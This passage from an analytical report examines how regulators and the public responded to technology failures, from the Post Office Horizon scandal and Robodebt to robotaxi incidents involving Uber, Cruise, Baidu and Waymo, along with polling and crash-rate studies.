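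Later opinion has depended on energy prices and climate as well as on memories of the accident. In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear power both just before Fukushima and a year after it. Support fell to 44% in 2016, when fuel was cheap, and reached 61% in 2025. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices, and by then 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. People seem to have seen more benefit in nuclear power again once energy became scarce, as the second Swiss panel would suggest. By then Germany had dismantled much of its nuclear industry, and renewed public support could not quickly restore it.

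### The Post Office's Horizon system

A plane crash is obvious at once, but faulty software can lead to wrongful accusations for years if officials insist that it works. The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in 1999. Most Post Office branches are run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who had to repay any money missing from their accounts. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft or false accounting, and IBTimes UK's *Post Office Horizon Scandal* reports that 1,000 operators were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015.

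Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs in the system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). Williams thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the false shortfalls. Another 59 had contemplated suicide, 10 of whom had attempted it, according to The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025). More than 10,000 people are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

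The belief that Horizon worked was hard to disprove because people who held it took each shortfall as evidence that a sub-postmaster had stolen money. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to that evidence. The victims were scattered around the country, so each case looked like one person's dishonesty. Boeing's defenders similarly blamed the pilots after the Lion Air crash, but a second crash less than five months later ended that argument.

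The courts changed the official position before the public took much notice. In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Although journalists had reported the problem since 2009, wide public anger came only in January 2024, after ITV broadcast a drama about the campaign, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The drama gave viewers victims they could recognise, but it also appeared after the judgments had settled who was right, and one case cannot show whether it would have had the same effect without them.

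### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had received too much welfare. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two figures differed, the system raised a debt.

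The arithmetic fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

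The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Estimates of the number of victims vary because some count everyone who received a notice, a group Information Age puts at 526,000.

Officials had many warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries. The royal commission later heard that officials had also ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. Labor promised an inquiry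 into the scheme and, after winning the 2022 election, set up the royal commission. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Robodebt looked successful for the same reason that Horizon looked reliable. Every wrongly calculated debt that someone paid counted as money saved, so the errors made the results look better. People who were distressed, ill or poor often could not contest a letter, and their silence looked like agreement that they owed the money.

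The scheme was also easy to justify to voters, few of whom object to recovering money from people who have cheated. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that the head of the commission, Catherine Holmes, found that welfare fraud was minuscule and that ministers of several governments had given a different impression. If the public believed the ministers, it may have tolerated the scheme because it thought the people receiving the letters deserved them. This is an inference from what officials said and did, because no repeated polls like those on the MAX or nuclear power tracked opinion on Robodebt or Horizon while they operated. Alternatively, most Australians and Britons may not have known that anything was wrong.

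## When driverless-car companies kept or lost permission to operate

Driverless cars fail on public streets, often on video, whereas Horizon and Robodebt did much of their damage out of public view. After a failure, officials have to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the company's permission to operate. In the United States, the states issue the permits, and Congress has never passed a safety law for autonomous vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can fine companies and oversees recalls, which for robotaxis are usually software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also a federal agency, investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it does not assign blame and cannot suspend a permit.

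### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving, at about 45 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data:

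1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.
2. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never recognised her as a pedestrian.
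3. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases before acting.
4. After that second, only harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use could have prevented the crash. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber relied on the operator to brake in emergencies, but the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The operator told investigators that the car's control screen had needed attention. Records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive.

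Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Uber's and Volvo's radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system working, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

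Uber's crash record had given little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. There were clearer warning signs in the company's management. Over about ten months, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked the video from inside the cars.

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered the state to suspend the company's testing there, though he had changed the state's rules that same month to allow cars with nobody at the wheel. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Fox 5 New York's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* reports that he also found the crash video released by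 police "disturbing and alarming".

The video made the crash look harder to avoid than it was. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same hour and found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the recording. In a police test there, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. Ducey had acted on vivid but incomplete evidence, 20 months before the NTSB published its findings.

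Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, and sold its self-driving division in 2020. The NTSB found many faults in how Uber managed safety but did not accuse it of hiding facts from investigators, so a company can lose permission without deceiving anyone.

### What Cruise told its regulators

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. A driverless Cruise car then ran over the pedestrian, stopped, and pulled forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath. The human driver fled, and police judged that driver most at fault.

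Cruise later published an engineering firm's findings on why the car had moved. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was supposed to pull over. A mapping error also kept it from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor.

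Luu's notes also show what Cruise knew the next day, and when it briefed officials:

| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells colleagues in a company chat that the car moved after the collision |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 employees join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders decide not to give the media the full video or change a press statement that leaves out the dragging |
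| 10:30 am | Cruise plays the video for NHTSA, but it freezes or goes black at key moments, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 am | The same happens in a briefing for the California DMV and the highway patrol |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA a written report that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 pm | The video plays properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who notice the dragging and ask about it |

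The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account of the 11:30 briefing. It states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise handed over the full video on 13 October, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators in the briefings. It concluded that the company meant to let the video "speak for itself" and was preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first impact. However, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report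 To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The law firm's finding and the admission are compatible because one concerns the spoken briefings and the other a written record, but the admission makes it harder to accept an innocent explanation for the company's conduct as a whole.

### Whether the harm or the silence cost the permit

The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the service continue for another three weeks. The first impact was therefore not enough for the DMV to suspend Cruise's permit. Both grounds in the suspension order concern what happened next, when the car moved 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. The first is that this movement showed that the cars might not respond safely after a collision. The second is that Cruise failed to disclose it, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

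The DMV found out about the dragging and Cruise's silence at almost the same time, so it is unclear from the order of events which mattered more. The dragging could have justified a suspension by itself, because the whole fleet had the faulty software. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to correct it. NHTSA was also looking into three other incidents involving pedestrians, although the collision was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles of driving.

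Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's silence for the suspension, which it called "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". But Cruise had hired the firm, which did not interview any regulators. The firm also had no mandate to assess whether the cars were safe, so it could hardly have concluded that the DMV acted because they were unsafe.

The later penalties were all for Cruise's reporting, not for the crash itself. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. It paid a further $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also records that the company had corrected four earlier crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose approval a robotaxi company needs to charge for rides.

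If Cruise had been candid, it would probably still have faced some restriction until it fixed the software, though this is a guess because the DMV has never had to say what it would have done. Cruise's silence gave the DMV a reason to doubt whatever the company said about the fix, which may be why the suspension covered all its driverless cars and had no end date.

Cruise paused its operations nationwide after the suspension, and its chief executive and eleven other people left. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. Losing the permit made both problems worse, but a company with plenty of money and fewer rivals might have survived it.

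### Two mass stoppages

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, Gioino reports, citing Bloomberg, Beijing suspended new autonomous-driving permits nationwide. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or move into more cities.

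The harm was mostly disruption, yet the decision affected every robotaxi company in China, including those whose cars had kept running. The experiments on algorithms found spillover in people's opinions, but in China it shaped policy. Chinese officials perhaps had a better reason to generalize than the misled participants did, since after seeing one fleet freeze, they could reasonably want to check whether others might. The decision was milder than the suspension of Cruise in one respect, because it blocked expansion but left existing permits in place.

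Something similar had happened in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. Waymo had between 800 and 1,000 cars in the city, and those that stopped got in the way of emergency vehicles. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo changed its software, and California left the company's permits unchanged.

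The two stoppages caused the same kind of harm but had very different consequences. One possible reason is that the Wuhan cars failed without a power cut. Another is that the Chinese government can stop expansion nationwide with a single decision, while in the United States each state would have to act separately. San Francisco had little say because the state issues the permits.

### Waymo keeps expanding

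On 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut, California's DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the company had been limited mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles. In January, Waymo used its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area, which included San Diego and Sacramento. The commission took until August to decide, and several incidents happened in the meantime.

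Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where the law requires drivers to wait. The company updated its software, but the school district reported further violations, and a recall followed in December. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that the company contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* also mentions another recall, prompted by trouble on flooded roads.

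Other Waymo cars drove past police at a crime scene in Atlanta and blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. California has since adopted rules for emergencies. Sierra Daily News reports that local officials can now declare a temporary zone that robotaxis must leave or avoid, and that a company whose cars ignore it may face restrictions or suspension.

The CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's request on 14 August. The incidents may have slowed the decision, but none of them had stopped the company from gaining wider permission to operate.

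Days earlier, a pedestrian had died in Dallas after a collision that began much like Cruise's. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a man who had stepped into the street, throwing him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and was already slowing. It was moving at about 5 miles per hour when he hit its left rear side, and it stopped and stayed where it was. Police said nobody was at fault, although the SUV was going 35 miles per hour in a 30 zone.

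Waymo told the police and the public how fast its car was going, how far away it had detected the man and how it had responded. Brad Templeton, a driverless-car specialist, contrasted this with Cruise's handling of the aftermath of its own crash, which he argued had contributed to the company's closure. The comparison is the closest available test of candour, but Waymo's car, unlike Cruise's, had not dragged anyone, so Waymo risked little by being open. The Dallas case therefore does not show how Waymo would behave when the facts were damaging, which is when candour matters most.

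### The freeway order

Waymo lost some permission three months later, after incidents that injured nobody. On 18 May 2026 its cars had driven into construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides there, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

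On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of an officer swerving in front of it spread widely. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), department spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

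The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Before lifting the order, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for lifting the order.

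Waymo's overall record did not prevent the order. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and according to a background paper for the California Assembly, they have driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, about 12 times the distance Cruise had covered at the time of its crash. An average over all those miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave around roadworks, which was the DMV's concern. The good record may have helped keep the restriction narrow, but the DMV could also have limited it to freeways just because the problem was there.

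### Comparing the cases

| Case | Harm | Fault | Candour towards officials | Safety record at the time | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | One death | Operator distracted; Uber's safety culture contributed | No finding of concealment | 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, nearly all caused by others | Arizona suspended testing; Uber stopped everywhere for nine months |
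| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Serious injury | Human driver for the first impact; Cruise for the dragging | Did not mention the dragging | First pedestrian injury in over 5 million miles | California suspended all driverless permits; closure 14 months later |
| Waymo, power cut, December 2025 | Blocked roads | Power cut and software | No known concealment | Far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | City hearing and software update |
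| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Minor injury to a child | Child ran into the road; under investigation | Contacted NHTSA the same day | As above | Federal investigation |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Passengers stuck for up to two hours | Baidu's system | Unclear | Unclear | Beijing halted new permits for all companies |
| Waymo, Dallas, August 2026 | One death | Nobody, according to police | Shared the car's data | Far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | None reported |
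| Waymo, California freeways, November 2026 | None | Waymo's software | No known concealment | Strong overall, but more than a dozen earlier incursions | Barred from the state's freeways; Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

The severity of an accident is a poor predictor of whether a company keeps its permission to operate. Uber's testing in Arizona ended after a death in Tempe, while Waymo faced no restrictions after a death in Dallas. Two of the broadest restrictions followed failures that did no known physical harm. This fits Slovic's argument that an accident matters for what it signals about the future. Officials had little reason to expect another collision like the one in Dallas, but after three cars drove into the same closure, they had reason to think a fourth might.

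Fault fits officials' decisions better. Whenever they revoked or suspended a company's permission to operate, its software or management had failed. Yet Waymo's software also failed during the power cut and around school buses, and the company kept its permits. Gioino reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin hit trees, poles, buses and trucks in a single month, and EVwire reported in November 2026 that Tesla had expanded its service there to about 440 square miles. A company at fault seems to risk losing its permit but does not always lose it.

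Companies could lose permission to operate without concealing anything, since neither Uber nor Waymo appears to have hidden anything before the orders against them. Concealment may affect how much permission a company loses. The same regulator barred Cruise from running any driverless car in California but barred Waymo only from freeways. But a Cruise car had seriously injured someone and Waymo's cars had not, which could explain the difference equally well.

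Officials may also be judging whether a company can find and fix its own faults. Waymo's June recall did not keep its cars out of construction zones, and the order followed when they went back in. Aviation regulators similarly let the 737 MAX fly after one crash and grounded it after a second. If so, candour would matter because officials cannot trust a repair if they cannot trust the company's account of what went wrong. This explanation resembles the wartime thesis, except that people expect a successful repair rather than victory. The Austin school bus case fits this explanation poorly, because Waymo kept operating even though the violations continued after an update.

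These cases can suggest what influenced the decisions, but they can't show how much each factor mattered. There are only seven, they differ from one another in several ways, and the decisions came from different governments under different laws. Publicity also often accompanied the other factors. Videos of the crash or near miss circulated before both Arizona's order and the freeway ban became public. A better test would compare two companies in the same state whose cars made the same mistake, where only one company disclosed it promptly.

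The decisions are also poor evidence about public tolerance. Neither the Cruise order nor the DMV's stated reasons for the freeway ban weighs the lives that driverless cars might save or mentions public opinion. Officials judged whether the cars were dangerous, and a company could fail that test even if most voters still wanted its cars on the road.

Companies often withdrew further than officials required. Uber stopped in every city before Arizona had acted, Cruise paused nationwide after losing its permits in one state, and Waymo left freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas because of an order that applied only in California. Each had permits elsewhere to protect. Waymo has also withdrawn without a regulator's involvement. In June 2025 it suspended service in downtown Los Angeles after protesters against immigration raids burned at least six of its cars. Activists there claimed that the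 police had access to the cars' camera footage, and none of the anger was about crashes.

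## Public opinion on driverless cars as accidents and experience accumulate

GrowSF's two polls in San Francisco are the best record of how residents' opinions of driverless cars change. Between September 2023 and July 2025, support rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Strong support doubled from 19% to 38% and strong opposition fell by more than half, while the shares somewhat in favor or somewhat opposed changed by no more than four points.

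GrowSF favours the cars, but its question was even-handed, and the 23-point rise is far too large to be chance, given a margin of error of 3.5 points. It also asked 539 supporters to give their reasons in their own words. The most common was safety compared with human driving, followed by dependability or efficiency (18%), safety compared with ride-shares (16%) and convenience (9%). GrowSF concluded that the safety record had probably helped to change minds. That may be right, but people often give a respectable reason for an opinion they hold on other grounds, and those who supported the cars in 2025 may have done so all along.

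The first poll took place a month before the Cruise collision and the second 21 months after it, so support could have dropped sharply in late 2023 and then recovered without either poll showing it. Cruise had also left the streets by the second poll, and some voters may have become more supportive of driverless cars because the company that worried them was gone. Between 2021 and 2024, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police, including 38 in 2023 and 32 in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes in 2023 across all its cities. Cruise published no mileage, so nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates.

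In the San Francisco Chronicle's poll of 1,077 registered voters in May 2026, 42% called the cars a good thing and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 67% in GrowSF's earlier poll, because GrowSF's question offered no middle answer. If people with mixed feelings lean about two to one towards allowing the cars, the two polls agree. But opinion may have cooled after the power cut of December 2025, which residents still remember, according to Mass Transit. Only a repeat of the same question could show whether support fell.

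In the Chronicle poll, 54% of moderates and 25% of progressives called the cars a good thing. Both groups had seen the same cars on the same streets, so most of the difference must come from the voters themselves. Berinsky made a similar argument about people who disagree over a war's prospects. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, thinks progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens jobs.

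### National surveys before and after two crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Its surveys cover a period that includes both the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Main event since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
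| December 2017 | 63% | |
| 2019 | 71% | Uber test car kills a pedestrian |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2025 | About 60% | Cruise car drags a pedestrian |

Fear of driverless cars had been falling before the fatal Uber crash, but Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that it rose again within months. According to the Cars.com article *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, AAA blamed widely reported accidents. But Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, told Insurance Journal (2019) that the rise could also "simply be due to a fear of the unknown". By 2022 fear was lower than before the crash, so any damage the crash did to public opinion was not permanent.

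The 13-point rise in 2023 came before the Cruise crash. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, which gives the figures, highlights Tesla and its Autopilot system. Autopilot assists a human driver but does not replace one, yet 22% of Americans in the same AAA survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Crashes involving Tesla's customers may therefore have made people more afraid of robotaxis, which would be a case of spillover outside the laboratory.

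The Cruise crash had no visible effect on trust. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that 9% of drivers said they trusted self-driving cars in both the 2023 survey and the one a year later, rising to 13% by 2025. But so few people trusted the cars before the crash that trust could not have fallen much.

AAA's surveys have an advantage over most others because AAA repeats its questions. In the summer of 2025, 45% of Americans told the Marist Poll they were likely to try a self-driving taxi. A few weeks later, 22% told YouGov they would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount. The questions differed, and nothing that happened in those weeks could explain a gap that large. Comparing figures from different pollsters can therefore easily suggest a trend that does not exist.

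News outlets have reported more than once that attitudes are warming. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, did so on 1 October 2026, while noting that many people were not ready to give up the wheel. The clearest evidence of warming comes from the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report. In August 2025, about 70% of its respondents would not ride in a robotaxi, and Molla (2025), in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*, found no improvement over that summer even though the services had expanded. By March 2026 the share had fallen to 53%, a large change in seven months if the questions were comparable.

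Gallup polling found no such warming between 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who saw driverless cars as the safest option fell from 18% to 13%, and the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. Yet the share who expected the cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, as UPI's *Gallup* (2026) reports. People had become surer that the technology would spread without thinking it any safer, so not every kind of optimism can be treated as expected success.

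YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, a survey from November 2026, comes closer to measuring expected success. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to think they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. On the wartime thesis, such people should be fairly tolerant. But in the studies of acceptance thresholds, most people required driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers.

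### How safe the cars have been

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body, published the most useful independent study of Waymo's safety in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to solve a problem of unequal records. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore did the following:

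1. They took every federal report on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and dropped incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. This left 736 crashes.
2. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe in 159 cases, or 22%, and counted every "maybe" as a yes.
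3. They kept the 64 of these crashes that involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel, because only Waymo published its mileage.
4. They compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone. The advantage varied by city:

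| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers, all | Waymo, all | Human drivers, with injury | Waymo, with injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 4.63 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 2.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 4.01 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.48 | 3.60 | 1.42 | 0 |
| All four | 4.06 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 0.28 |

Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, the city where its cars have the most public support. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small gap may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the table supports this. San Francisco's drivers have injury crashes about as often as Phoenix's, but San Francisco police record only about a third as many crashes without injuries. Arizona's reporting threshold is lower, at $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California, but this does not fully explain the difference, because Los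 Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and twice as many recorded crashes without injuries. People are more likely to report crashes that cause injuries, and Waymo had 76% fewer of these than human drivers in San Francisco, though that figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes. The figures for Austin mean little because Waymo had just two crashes there.

Critics had several objections. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* points out that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's crashes may have been milder because its cars drove on slower streets. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were also empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also accept that the human average includes drunk and distracted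 drivers, so beating it does not prove that a car is safe. This last objection is about what standard to set, and doesn't change the finding that Waymo did better than the drivers actually on the road.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers did rely on their own judgment in reading the crash accounts, but a different method gives almost the same result. In September 2026 Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 Waymo crashes against 1,026 for human drivers. That is 3.8 human crashes per million miles, compared with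 1.5 in the IIHS study. Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported human crashes and presumably count slighter injuries, so their totals are much higher for both humans and machines. Because the two methods still agree on the ratio, it is unlikely that either one produced Waymo's advantage by itself.

There is much less evidence about the worst crashes. No Waymo in the IIHS study was in a fatal crash, but at the human rate there would have been only about one in 50 million miles. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict but far too few to show anything. The lack of data is also central to a dispute in New York. According to Miller (2026), Impact NYC reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller thinks this is wrong. Only two of the 64 crashes in the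 IIHS study caused serious injury, so small differences in how researchers classify such crashes can change the rate a great deal.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* argues that cities with Waymo have not become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. But in the areas IIHS studied, human drivers covered more than 4,000 miles for every mile a Waymo drove. A fleet that small could not have changed a city's total much even if it never crashed. The article also quotes Koopman's complaint that companies that have broken traffic rules "want a social license to break rules in dangerous ways".

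### What people believe about the cars' safety

Few people share the IIHS's assessment. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed in spring 2026 considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any means of transport. The University of Southern California researchers could not tell whether respondents distrusted Waymo's technology or the human drivers around it. By contrast, 75% of Americans in a YouGov poll (2026) said that driving a car is safe.

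A growing fleet can make driverless cars seem more dangerous even as they become safer. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its rate per mile fell. If a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate drops by a quarter, it will have three times as many crashes. Residents see or hear about individual crashes but can't observe the rate, so accident news will probably become more frequent as a company expands, even if its cars improve.

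Perceived success also depends on more than crashes. Axios San Francisco (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the city's firework display on 4 July 2026, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie urged the state to set tougher standards before letting companies expand further. The IIHS study came out three weeks later, and its findings and the mayor's concern could both be valid, because cars that rarely hit anyone can still block streets.

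Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, thinks the public should judge the cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". One obstacle is that companies report their results differently, and some do not report their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) argues that the lack of a common reporting standard adds to public distrust. Waymo says it supports one.

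### Why people who have ridden are more comfortable

In February 2026, 40% of Americans who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). A larger survey at about the same time found a similar gap, with 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car saying they would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*).

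Riders may have seen that the cars drive well (perceived success) or got used to them (familiarity), or people who already liked the cars may have been the ones who tried them (self-selection).

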